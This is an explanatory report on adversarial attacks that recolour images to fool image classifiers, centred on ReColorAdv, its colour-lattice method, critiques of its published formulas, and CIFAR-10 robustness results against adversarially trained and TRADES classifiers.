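# Adversarial attacks that recolour images: ReColorAdv, related colour attacks and the defences tried against them

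## Adversarial examples and the measurement of colour change

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "lorry". An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would still label it correctly. Most research on adversarial examples studies faint noise, which changes each pixel slightly and independently of its neighbours. Recolouring attacks instead change an image's colours in a regular way, for instance by making all its reds paler. One such attack, ReColorAdv, from Laidlaw and Feizi's *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), applies a single colour function to every pixel.

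Researchers define "adversarial example" in different ways. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, preferred a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary image. The narrower definition fits the colour attacks, because they all begin with an ordinary image that the classifier labels correctly.

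### What the attacker may do, and how researchers keep score

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input. A study must also state what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole classifier, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit images and read the answers, but can still build a substitute classifier, attack that, and hope the resulting images also fool the target. Such success is called transfer.

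Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under a given attack. Union accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every attack in a set, and it can be well below the robust accuracy for any single attack. If a classifier mislabels 40 of 100 images under one attack and 50 under another, its robust accuracies are 60% and 50%, but its union accuracy can be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many images it mislabels under both.

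Both scores are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them, because a weak attack fails on some images where a better one would succeed. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be less robust than first reported.

### The additive threat model

In the additive threat model each pixel value may change separately, within a bound on the total or the largest change. If x is the original image, written as a list of n numbers, the attacker chooses a list of changes δ and submits x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Two ways of measuring the size of δ are common:

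$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

A colour pixel normally consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 lets each number change by up to 8, so a pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) may become anything from (112, 56, 192) to (128, 72, 208). The same bound appears as 8 in some papers where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and as 0.031 in some where they run from 0 to 1.

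The norms permit different changes. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels and contain 3,072 values each. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74. An ℓ2 bound of that size would also let an attacker turn one black pixel white and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

### Projected gradient descent

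To search within such a bound, a white-box attacker needs a measure of how badly the classifier is doing. The loss serves for this: it is a number that rises as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, pushes the loss up in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool, and *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) still describes it as the most widely used way of generating attacks during training. Under an ℓ∞ bound it runs as follows:

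1. Start at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Bring any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, S for the set of allowed changes, θ for the classifier's weights and y for the correct label:

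$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

If a pixel value was originally 120 and is now 127, a step of 2 raises it to 129 and the projection lowers it to 128.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed image. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from attacks with ℓ∞ bounds on two datasets of small images.

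### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images generated during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over attacks:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the allowed change that most increases the loss. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, and PGD attacks the updated model on the next batch.

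A CIFAR-10 network trained against seven PGD steps of size 2 within a bound of 8 labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. Attack images made on other networks did less damage. With seven-step images from an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, and with images from a copy given only ordinary training it was 86.0%. Small networks trained against strong attacks sometimes learned only to give every image the same label.

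Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any gap between the classifier's outputs on the clean image and on its attacked version. A weight on the penalty, written 1/λ, sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

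Raising that weight from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

Both methods take the maximum over a set of changes that the designer fixes in advance, and the training objective does not cover images changed in other ways. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ bound as a proxy for visual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

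### One brightened photograph

Multiplying every pixel value in a photograph by 1.1 looks to a viewer like the same scene in slightly stronger light. A value of 60 becomes 66, which is within the ℓ∞ bound of 8, but a value of 200 becomes 220, which is not. Any value above 80 changes by more than 8, and a single such value puts the whole photograph outside the threat model. Laidlaw and Feizi give the general condition that changing the brightness by up to a proportion ε₂ can break an ℓ∞ bound of ε₁ wherever a pixel value exceeds ε₁/ε₂.

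Loosening the bound to 25/255 would admit the brightened photograph, but it would also admit one in which every value moves up or down by 25 at random, which covers the picture in heavy grain. The bound limits how far each value moves but does not require the values to move together. When they do, edges and shading survive, which is why Laidlaw and Feizi allow ReColorAdv about 25/255 per channel when it works in red, green and blue.

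Changes in position raise the same problem as changes in brightness. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one in any such norm. StAdv, a 2018 attack by Xiao and colleagues, exploits this by moving pixels slightly along a smooth flow field, which bends the image a little without changing the pixels' colours.

### Colour spaces

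A colour space is a system of coordinates for colours. RGB, which most classifiers take as input, records the intensities of red, green and blue. Visible change is harder to limit in RGB because distance in it corresponds only weakly to perceived difference, and no single coordinate represents brightness.

HSV describes RGB colours by hue (the position on a colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and value (the largest of the three RGB intensities). It suits simple editing because a program can change the hue without changing the other two coordinates. As in RGB, distances between colours in HSV do not accurately match how different the colours look. Laidlaw and Feizi also found the conversion from RGB awkward for gradient methods because its derivative is discontinuous.

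Lab and CIELUV are colour spaces designed so that equal distances look about equally large. Each has a lightness coordinate, L, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and two colour coordinates. In Lab, the colour coordinates run roughly from green to red and from blue to yellow. In CIELUV, they are called U and V.

The difference from RGB appears when the same change is made to two different colours. Below, the blue value rises by 60, once from a middle grey and once from the brightest pure green. The distances come from the standard formulas for computer displays.

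| Change in (R, G, B) | RGB distance | CIELUV distance | Lab distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (128, 128, 128) to (128, 128, 188) | 60 | 50 | 34 |
| Green (0, 255, 0) to (0, 255, 60) | 60 | 7 | 10 |

The grey turns clearly blue, while the green barely changes. The grey's change is larger in both CIELUV and Lab, but the ratio is about seven to one in CIELUV and about three to one in Lab, so neither can be an exact measure of what people see. Both also compare single colours, without accounting for whether the colour is on a wall or a face.

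### LPIPS: a distance between whole images

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares images through the internal activations of a neural network, meaning the numbers its layers produce on the way to an answer. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, defined it like this. Pass both images through the same network. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel; scale that list to length 1. Subtract the two images' lists from each other, multiply each channel by a weight, and square the length of the result. Average over positions and add up the layers:

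$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled activations for the two images, H and W are the height and width of layer l, and the channel weights w come from human judgements.

Those judgements came from people who saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, warping and shifts of lightness, colour, contrast and saturation. Distances from three standard classification networks, before any tuning of the weights, agreed with the human choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for plain ℓ2 distance. People agreed with one another 74% of the time. The networks therefore closed about half of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement, but they still leave considerable room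 for error on any particular picture.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which uses LPIPS to train classifiers, sets all the channel weights to 1 and takes the square root of the sum. With equal weights, a distance of 0.25 by the formula above is 0.5 by this one, so thresholds from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Three standards of acceptability

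Papers on colour attacks often claim that their images are "imperceptible", which can mean any of three things. It can mean that a person shown both the altered image and the original cannot tell them apart, or that a person who has never seen the original takes the altered image for an ordinary picture. It can also mean only that a person would still give the image the same label, however odd it looks.

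A photograph of a red car convincingly recoloured blue can be distinguished from the original, but it arouses no suspicion and keeps its label. A portrait recoloured to have a green face also keeps its label, since it still shows a person, but it is obviously altered. An unsuspicious image can also lose the original label, as when a picture of a cat is changed into a flawless picture of a dog.

Each standard needs its own experiment. Zhang, Isola and their co-authors tested for indistinguishability by showing viewers two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap between them, and asking whether the patches were the same. The answer depends on the conditions, because viewers with more time or a reason to look hard will find more differences. To test for suspicion, an experimenter shows altered and real images one at a time and asks viewers to rate them. To test the label, the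 experimenter need only ask viewers what the picture shows.

The terms for attacks without a pixel bound are also unsettled. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi use "unrestricted" for any image that people label one way and the classifier another, including pictures with a conspicuous sticker on them. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) considered earlier usage imprecise and set stricter conditions in *SCOOTER*. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the classifier must get it wrong, and the average human rating of how modified the image looks must stay within a small tolerance of the average for real images. They call this last condition "imperceptibility", but their raters judge each image without the original beside it, so it belongs with the unsuspicious standard. This report uses "unrestricted attack" in a sense close to theirs, for an attack that has no pixel-distance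 bound, preserves the image's meaning and keeps the image plausible.

Laidlaw and Feizi held ReColorAdv to the strictest standard, designing its limits to keep the altered image indistinguishable from the original. Attackers probably do not need to meet that standard. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to meet it and, as of 2018, had found no compelling case. In one of their examples, someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can visibly crop or distort the picture, because viewers want to see the match and will tolerate the changes.

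## ReColorAdv: one learned colour function for every pixel

ReColorAdv searches for a rule for changing colours and applies it to the whole image. The rule can be intricate, for example lightening reds, leaving greens unchanged and shifting pale blues towards violet. But its only input is a pixel's colour, so two pixels of the same colour always get the same new colour, wherever they are in the image.

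### The functional threat model

In a functional threat model, the attacker applies one function f to every pixel, where the additive model allows each pixel its own change. Laidlaw and Feizi write it as

$$(x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

In a colour image, each xᵢ is one pixel's three colour values, and f returns three new ones. Laidlaw and Feizi built only this colour version, but the definition also covers other kinds of data. For example, an attacker could raise the volume of a whole recording, or replace a word with the same synonym throughout a document.

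Unlike an additive attack, a functional attack cannot draw a pattern on an evenly coloured wall, because all the wall's pixels must change in the same way. But the definition alone puts no limit on how f treats different colours. For example, f could swap black and white or turn everything grey, so a usable attack needs further limits.

### Capping the shift and keeping it smooth

The first limit is a cap on how far any colour may move:

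$$|f(x_i) - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every colour } x_i$$

A cap alone does not prevent ugly results. Suppose shades of grey run from 0 to 1 and the cap is 0.1. The function could raise a shade of 0.50 to 0.60 and lower its neighbour, 0.51, to 0.41. Two shades that a viewer could hardly tell apart would then differ by 0.19 and be in reverse order, and a clear sky would break up into bands.

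The second limit therefore requires similar colours to move in similar ways. Write s(x) = f(x) − x for the shift of a colour x, meaning the new colour minus the old. Any two colours a and b within a distance r of each other must then satisfy

$$\|s(a) - s(b)\| \le \epsilon_{\text{smooth}}$$

In the example, one shade shifts by +0.10 and the other by −0.10, and this difference of 0.20 would exceed any strict value of ε_smooth. Under such a limit, if green pixels become lighter, yellow-green pixels must become lighter too.

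Laidlaw and Feizi also considered a more familiar smoothness condition from mathematics, the Lipschitz condition, which limits how far apart two outputs can be in proportion to their inputs:

$$\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\| \le \kappa \|x_i - x_j\|$$

They rejected the Lipschitz condition because, for every κ, it allows a constant function, which erases the picture by giving every pixel the same colour. Adding a cap of 0.1 would rule out a constant function on any image whose shades span more than 0.2, but an attacker could still erase some of the detail. With κ = 1, for example, the attacker could raise every shade below 0.4 by 0.1, lower every shade above 0.6 by 0.1, and turn everything in between into 0.5. This satisfies both the cap and the Lipschitz condition but removes all detail in the middle greys. The condition on shifts can exclude this function, because the shift falls from +0.1 to −0.1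 across the middle range. Setting κ below 1 in the Lipschitz condition would exclude the function that leaves every colour unchanged.

### Storing the function on a lattice

To make it possible to search for f, ReColorAdv represents it with a finite set of numbers. It places a regular lattice of points in the three-dimensional colour space and stores a new colour for each point. A colour between lattice points is mapped to a weighted average of the new colours at the eight corners of the small box around it, a method called trilinear interpolation. Film colourists store their colour corrections in the same form, a 3D lookup table.

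In RGB the lattice has 25 points along each axis. If the first point is at 0 and the last at 1, neighbouring points are 1/24 apart, or about 10.6 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Take a purple pixel with the values (153, 51, 204), which are (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) on the scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 24 gives its position on the lattice, (14.4, 4.8, 19.2), counting points from 0. It lies between points 14 and 15 on the red axis, 4 and 5 on the green axis, and 19 and 20 on the blue axis. Being 0.4 of the way from 14 to 15, it gives weight 0.6 to point 14 and 0.4 to point 15. The weights on the green axis are 0.2 and 0.8, and on the blue axis 0.8 and 0.2. Each corner's weight is the product of its three axis weights. Suppose the search has arrived at these shifts in the red value:

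| Corner (R, G, B) | Weight | Red shift | Weight × shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 4, 19) | 0.096 | 0.05 | 0.0048 |
| (14, 4, 20) | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.0012 |
| (14, 5, 19) | 0.384 | 0.06 | 0.0230 |
| (14, 5, 20) | 0.096 | 0.07 | 0.0067 |
| (15, 4, 19) | 0.064 | 0.07 | 0.0045 |
| (15, 4, 20) | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.0013 |
| (15, 5, 19) | 0.256 | 0.08 | 0.0205 |
| (15, 5, 20) | 0.064 | 0.10 | 0.0064 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0684 |

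The pixel's red value rises by 0.0684, from 153 to about 170. If all eight corners lower green by 0.02 and blue by 0.05, the pixel becomes (170, 46, 191), a redder purple. Every other pixel in the image that started as (153, 51, 204) changes to the same colour.

Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, an interpolated shift cannot exceed the largest shift at the corners. ReColorAdv can therefore enforce the cap everywhere by enforcing it at the lattice points.

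In ReColorAdv, a pixel's new red value depends on its old red, green and blue values, so the function can raise the red in purple pixels and lower it in orange pixels that have the same amount of red. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Laidlaw and Feizi's paper, mistakenly thought the attack adjusted each channel separately. That would be a much simpler attack, with one curve each for red, green and blue.

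### Searching for a function that fools the classifier

The search adjusts the lattice colours to minimise the sum of two terms. One measures how far the classifier is from making a mistake, and the other measures how uneven the colour function is.

The first term uses the classifier's logits, the raw scores it gives to each label before choosing the highest. If g(x̃)ᵢ is the logit of label i for the altered image and y is the correct label, the term is

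$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max\Big(g(\tilde{x})_y - \max_{i \neq y} g(\tilde{x})_i,\; 0\Big)$$

Suppose a picture of a cat has a logit of 7.2 for "cat" and 5.1 for "dog", with every other label lower. The term is the difference, 2.1. If recolouring changes the two logits to 5.0 and 5.4, the classifier labels the picture "dog" and the term is 0. It stays at 0 even if the "dog" logit rises further above the "cat" logit.

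Laidlaw and Feizi print this difference in reverse, subtracting the correct label's logit from the others, but they cannot have run the attack that way. The printed expression is already at its minimum, 0, for any image that the classifier labels correctly. The unaltered image also has no unevenness to penalise, so a search that started there would have nothing to improve, yet their attack cut one classifier's accuracy to 3.0%.

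The slip probably comes from the loss they cite, f₆ in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The label in that formula is a target, a wrong label that the attacker wants the classifier to give, and minimising the loss pushes the classifier towards it. If the correct label is put in the target's place, minimising the loss pushes the classifier towards the correct answer. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) restates ReColorAdv's objective with the sign that makes sense for an attack aiming at any wrong label. The example commands in *ReColorAdv*, Laidlaw and Feizi's released code package, also fit this reading, since they specify a model and an attack but no target label.

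The second term replaces the strict smoothness condition, which is hard to enforce during a search. For each lattice point g in the lattice G, it adds up the differences between that point's shift s(g) and the shifts of its neighbours N(g):

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{g \in G} \; \sum_{h \in N(g)} \|s(g) - s(h)\|_2$$

The search minimises L_adv + λL_smooth, with λ = 0.05. The second term replaces the fixed limit ε_smooth, so rough functions are penalised but no longer forbidden.

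Each round of the search runs as follows:

1. Interpolate a new colour for every pixel from the current lattice.
2. Convert the altered image to RGB, if the lattice is in another colour space, and pass it to the classifier.
3. Calculate the margin term and the smoothness penalty.
4. Work out how each lattice value affects their sum, and move all the values a small step in the direction that lowers it.
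5. Clip any lattice colour that has moved further than the cap allows.

Adam, a standard optimiser, sets the step sizes by adjusting each parameter's step for the recent size of its gradients. Most steps are therefore close to the learning rate, here 0.001, whether the gradient is large or small. A lattice value that moves in the same direction at every step needs about 100 steps to reach a cap of 0.1. Laidlaw and Feizi used 300 steps to test classifiers and 100 to generate images during adversarial training. The commands in *perceptual advex*, the GitHub code for Laidlaw's later work with Singla and Feizi, use 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

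The margin term reaches its minimum of 0 once the classifier makes a mistake, so the later steps of a successful search can lower only the smoothness penalty. These steps even out the colour function until further smoothing would restore the correct label. The final images therefore tend to be only just misclassified.

After the last round, ReColorAdv returns the image from the round with the lowest loss. If that loss includes the penalty, the attack can discard an image that fools the classifier. For example, a round with a margin of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.5 has a lower total loss than one with a margin of 0 and a penalty of 1.0, but only the second image fools the classifier. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in their colour attack by returning an image that the classifier has mislabelled. If Laidlaw and Feizi did count the penalty, their results slightly understate what the attack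 can do.

### Why CIELUV, and how large its cap is

ReColorAdv works in any colour space that the search can convert back to RGB. Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV because the same cap on colour change has a similar visible effect on different colours in that space. In one of their examples, the RGB version leaves bright green patches on a photograph, while the CIELUV version looks more natural.

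CIELUV is calculated from X, Y and Z, three standard measures of light that a computer can derive from RGB. With Y set to 1 for white, and leaving aside a special rule for very dark colours, the formulas are

$$L = 116\,Y^{1/3} - 16, \qquad U = 13L(u' - u'_w), \qquad V = 13L(v' - v'_w)$$
$$u' = \frac{4X}{X+15Y+3Z}, \qquad v' = \frac{9Y}{X+15Y+3Z}$$

where u′ and v′ with the subscript w are the values for white. Every grey has U = V = 0.

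Having lightness on its own axis also helped keep the colours within an object consistent. When the lattice had many points along L, the attack sometimes gave the light and dark parts of one object different tints, so a white car might turn green where it was bright and purple in shade. Laidlaw and Feizi fixed this by using fewer points along L, which forces neighbouring levels of lightness to change together.

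ReColorAdv was stronger in two other colour spaces than in CIELUV. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, it left accuracy at 2.1% in an approximation of HSV and 2.6% in YPbPr, a colour encoding from video, compared with 4.4% in CIELUV. Laidlaw and Feizi set those two spaces aside because neither is perceptually accurate. They also tried RGB with caps of 0.1 for red, 0.05 for green and 0.15 for blue, because the eye is more sensitive to green than to blue. This left accuracy at 8.4%, almost the same as the 8.2% with equal caps.

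The main settings were these:

| | RGB | CIELUV |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 25 × 25 × 25 | 16 × 32 × 32 |
| Lattice points | 15,625 | 16,384 |
| Stored values | 46,875 | 49,152 |
| Cap on each scaled coordinate | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Smoothness weight λ | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The RGB cap of 0.1 is the 25/255 mentioned earlier. The CIELUV cap is less certain. Laidlaw and Feizi describe it as a change of at most 6 in L and 3 in U and V, and explain that people notice changes of colour more than changes of lightness. But they scale the coordinates to the range from 0 to 1 by

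$$\left(\frac{L}{100},\; \frac{U+100}{200},\; \frac{V+100}{200}\right)$$

With this scaling, 0.06 is a change of 6 in L but 12 in U and V. The attack would then have twice as much freedom in colour as in lightness, the opposite of the intended effect.

The difference is visible. By the standard formulas for computer displays, raising U and V by 3 turns a middle grey of (128, 128, 128) into about (132, 127, 124), which still looks grey. Raising them by 12 gives about (143, 125, 112), a distinct beige. The caps allow a total shift of up to about 7 CIELUV units on the first reading and 18 on the second.

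The figure of 12 seems more likely. Laidlaw and Feizi write that their RGB and CIELUV caps allow similar total amounts of change, and the RGB cap allows a middle grey to move from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), a shift of about 32 CIELUV units. A limit of 18 is closer to that than a limit of 7. The commands in *perceptual advex* also pass a single cap of 0.06 to the attack, without a smaller one for colour. Only the colour conversion in the source code can settle the matter. Anyone reusing the attack should check it, because the claim that the images are almost indistinguishable from the originals depends on which figure is right.

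A second flaw in the scaling is that it puts some highly saturated colours outside the lattice. In documentation for a colour function in the programming language R, Ihaka notes that U and V typically lie between −100 and 100 but that highly saturated colours can exceed these values. The brightest pure red on a computer display has a U of about 175, which scales to 1.375, well outside the lattice. Pure green and pure blue fall outside it along V. An implementation needs a rule for such colours, but the published algorithm does not include one.

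### What limits the colour function

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the CIELUV lattice has 49,152 adjustable values, sixteen times as many. The attack might therefore seem able to change each pixel independently, which would make it an additive attack.

On a suitable image, the lattice lets the attacker control every pixel independently, up to the cap of 25/255. Two colours can move independently if their boxes in the lattice have no corner in common. The RGB lattice has room for 12 such boxes along each axis, or 1,728 in total, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so each pixel's colour could lie in a different one of these boxes.

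In photographs, however, colours cluster. Pixels of identical colour must move together, and pixels with colours in the same box must nearly do so. Shifts within a box are interpolated from its eight corners, so the shifts of eight pixels in general position determine the shift of every other pixel in the box. With eight corners per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image can also use at most 8,192 of the 16,384 points in the CIELUV lattice, and the remaining points do not affect the classifier's output. Larger images are constrained further, since a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, about three times as many as the lattice.

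Laidlaw and Feizi's tests suggest that the attack does not need most of the lattice's flexibility. They tried the simpler attack that the NeurIPS reviewer had in mind, which uses a separate function for each channel. At the same resolution, it stores 75 values in RGB and 80 in CIELUV. In RGB, it left an undefended classifier at 9.3% accuracy, compared with 8.2% for the full lattice. In CIELUV, the figures were 8.4% and 4.4% respectively. An undefended classifier is easy to fool, so the full lattice may matter more against a defended one.

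The remaining restraint is the smoothness penalty. If it is a plain sum, as printed, and each point's neighbours are the six next to it, the RGB lattice has 45,000 neighbouring pairs and the sum counts each pair twice. Some examples show what λ = 0.05 then does, in the same units as the logits:

- Shifting every colour by the same amount costs nothing, since all the shifts are equal.
- Moving one lattice point by 0.1 while its neighbours stay put costs 0.06.
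- Moving half of the colour space by 0.1, with a sharp boundary across the whole lattice, costs about 6.
- Moving 1,024 separate boxes up or down at random, as in the contrived image, costs more than 100.

In the cat example, the whole margin was 2.1. The penalty therefore rules out noise in practice and favours broad tints, but it penalises small irregularities only slightly. This would explain the green and purple car, whose whites and greys occupy a narrow column of the colour space. Tinting the top of the column differently from the bottom disturbs few neighbouring pairs.

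The penalty also doesn't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Ten steps of 0.01 along a line of lattice points add as much to the penalty as a single jump of 0.1, because the formula adds lengths without squaring them. The strict condition on ε_smooth would have allowed the steps but not the jump.

These figures depend on adding up the pairs. If the code averaged over them, the penalty could never exceed 0.02 and would hardly affect the search until the classifier had made a mistake.

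A soft penalty also makes the attack's limits depend on the classifier. Doubling all of a classifier's logits leaves its predictions unchanged but doubles the margin term, so the search is more likely to end with a rough colour function. The same attack settings may therefore allow different sets of images for two classifiers, whereas an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows the same perturbations for both.

In a related criticism, Zhao and colleagues argue that ReColorAdv has no explicit space of colour changes, because it defines the changes in one space and constrains them in another. They say this prevents systematic study of a classifier's robustness. The criticism applies well to the smoothness penalty but less well to the cap, because ReColorAdv clips the stored lattice colours directly and an experimenter can widen or narrow the cap in measured steps.

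### Combining recolouring with small separate changes

An attacker can also recolour an image and then alter each pixel slightly. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that this combination can produce images that neither change can produce alone. Their Theorem 1 uses a simple functional model, in which f multiplies every shade in a greyscale image by the same number c, which lies between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂. The additive model may change each pixel by up to ε₁, with ε₂ > ε₁ > 0. The image must have at least two pixels, and at least one must be brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

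The combined model includes everything in the other two, since the attacker can choose c = 1 or make no separate changes. To show that it includes more, darken the image as far as the functional model allows and then lighten only the first pixel. With k = 1 − ε₂ for the darkest multiplier, the result is

$$\tilde{x} = (k x_1 + \epsilon_1,\; k x_2,\; \dots,\; k x_n)$$

The additive model cannot produce this image when x₂ > ε₁/ε₂, because the second pixel has changed by ε₂x₂, which is then more than ε₁. The functional model cannot produce it either, because matching the second pixel requires c = 1 − ε₂, which makes the first pixel too dark by ε₁.

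With ε₁ = 8/255 and ε₂ = 0.1, a two-pixel image with shades (0.5, 0.8) meets the brightness condition, since 0.8 is above 0.314. Darkening both pixels by a tenth gives (0.45, 0.72), and then lightening the first by 8/255 gives about (0.481, 0.72). The second pixel has moved by 0.08, well over the additive limit of 0.031. The first pixel is now 96% of its original value and the second is 90%, so no single multiplier fits both.

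On a graph of two pixels' shades, one on each axis, the additive model covers a small square around the original image and the functional model covers a line through that image. The combined model covers the band traced by sliding the square along the line. In this example the band has about five times the area of the square.

The published proof has a harmless sign error in the second pixel's change and a more serious gap. Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for any set of starting images that contains a bright enough one, but they only show that x̃ cannot be reached from one particular image. If the set contains every possible image, each model alone can reach every image, so combining them adds nothing. The theorem does hold for a single starting image, which is the case that matters for an attack.

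It also shows less about ReColorAdv than it may appear to, because ReColorAdv's colour function can treat different shades differently. With a cap of 0.1, it could turn 0.5 into 0.481 and 0.8 into 0.72 without an additive attack. It does need an additive attack to separate two pixels that start out the same. From the image (0.8, 0.8), a colour function can reach (0.7, 0.7), and separate changes of up to 8/255 can then produce (0.731, 0.7). The additive attack alone could not move either pixel that far. Real images contain many pixels of equal or nearly equal colour, so combining the two attacks gives the attacker more options.

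In their experiments, Laidlaw and Feizi apply the attacks to the image one after another and adjust the parameters of all the attacks together at every step. The search can then find a tint that leaves the classifier most vulnerable to the noise added afterwards.

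## ReColorAdv against adversarially trained and greyscale classifiers

In 2019 Laidlaw and Feizi tested ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without defences. It cut the accuracy of an undefended classifier from 92.2% to 3.0%. The most robust classifier, trained with TRADES, kept 59.2% accuracy under ReColorAdv alone, but only 5.7% when the attacker combined it with StAdv and an ℓ∞ attack.

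### The classifiers and the attacks

The undefended classifier was a ResNet-32, a fairly small 32-layer network with shortcut connections that let signals skip some layers. To make the adversarially trained versions, Laidlaw and Feizi trained an already working ResNet-32 for 50 more passes through the data, in batches of 500 images, half of them clean and half attacked. They made seven such classifiers, one for each of the three attacks (ReColorAdv, the ℓ∞ attack and StAdv) and one for each of the four combinations of these attacks.

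These classifiers were modest examples of adversarial training. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-32 kept 32.2% accuracy under a 100-step ℓ∞ attack, whereas the network that Mądry and colleagues trained entirely on attacked images kept 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The figures are only roughly comparable because the networks and the number of attack steps differ.

The TRADES classifier was probably a larger network than the other classifiers. Captions in Laidlaw and Feizi describe a TRADES-trained WideResNet, a design with many more channels in each layer, and the classifier's clean accuracy of 84.2% is close to the 84.9% that Zhang, Xing and colleagues reported for their TRADES network. Its lead may therefore come as much from its size as from its training.

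Unless otherwise noted, "ReColorAdv" here means the CIELUV version. The main tests ran each attack for 300 steps, and an appendix reports the same tests with 100 steps, the number used in training. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Attack | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | ReColorAdv | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Undefended | ℓ∞ | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv | 50.2 | 45.8 |
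| Trained on ℓ∞ | ReColorAdv | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| TRADES | ReColorAdv | 64.8 | 59.2 |
| TRADES | All three combined | 8.1 | 5.7 |

### More steps, lower accuracy

Tripling the number of steps in ReColorAdv lowered the accuracy of each of the three defended classifiers by 4 to 6 points. The classifiers and the permitted recolourings stayed the same, but the longer search found harmful colour functions that the shorter one had missed.

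Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because a failed search may have missed an image that fools the classifier. The TRADES classifier's true accuracy against the recolourings that ReColorAdv allows is therefore at most 59.2%. Two measurements are too few to show whether the measured accuracy would have levelled off after 300 steps or kept falling.

The optimiser's small steps help explain why 100 steps were too few. A lattice value needs about 60 steps in one direction to reach the CIELUV cap, which leaves few steps to reverse a bad start.

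This is awkward for training because the attack has to run again on every batch. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per training image on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and Feizi used 100, but their training attack was still noticeably weaker than the one in their tests.

### Why ℓ∞ training protected better than training on ReColorAdv

The classifier trained only on ℓ∞ noise resisted ReColorAdv better than the one trained on ReColorAdv itself, keeping 50.6% accuracy compared with 45.8%. Under the ℓ∞ attack at 100 steps, the ReColorAdv-trained classifier kept just 6.8%.

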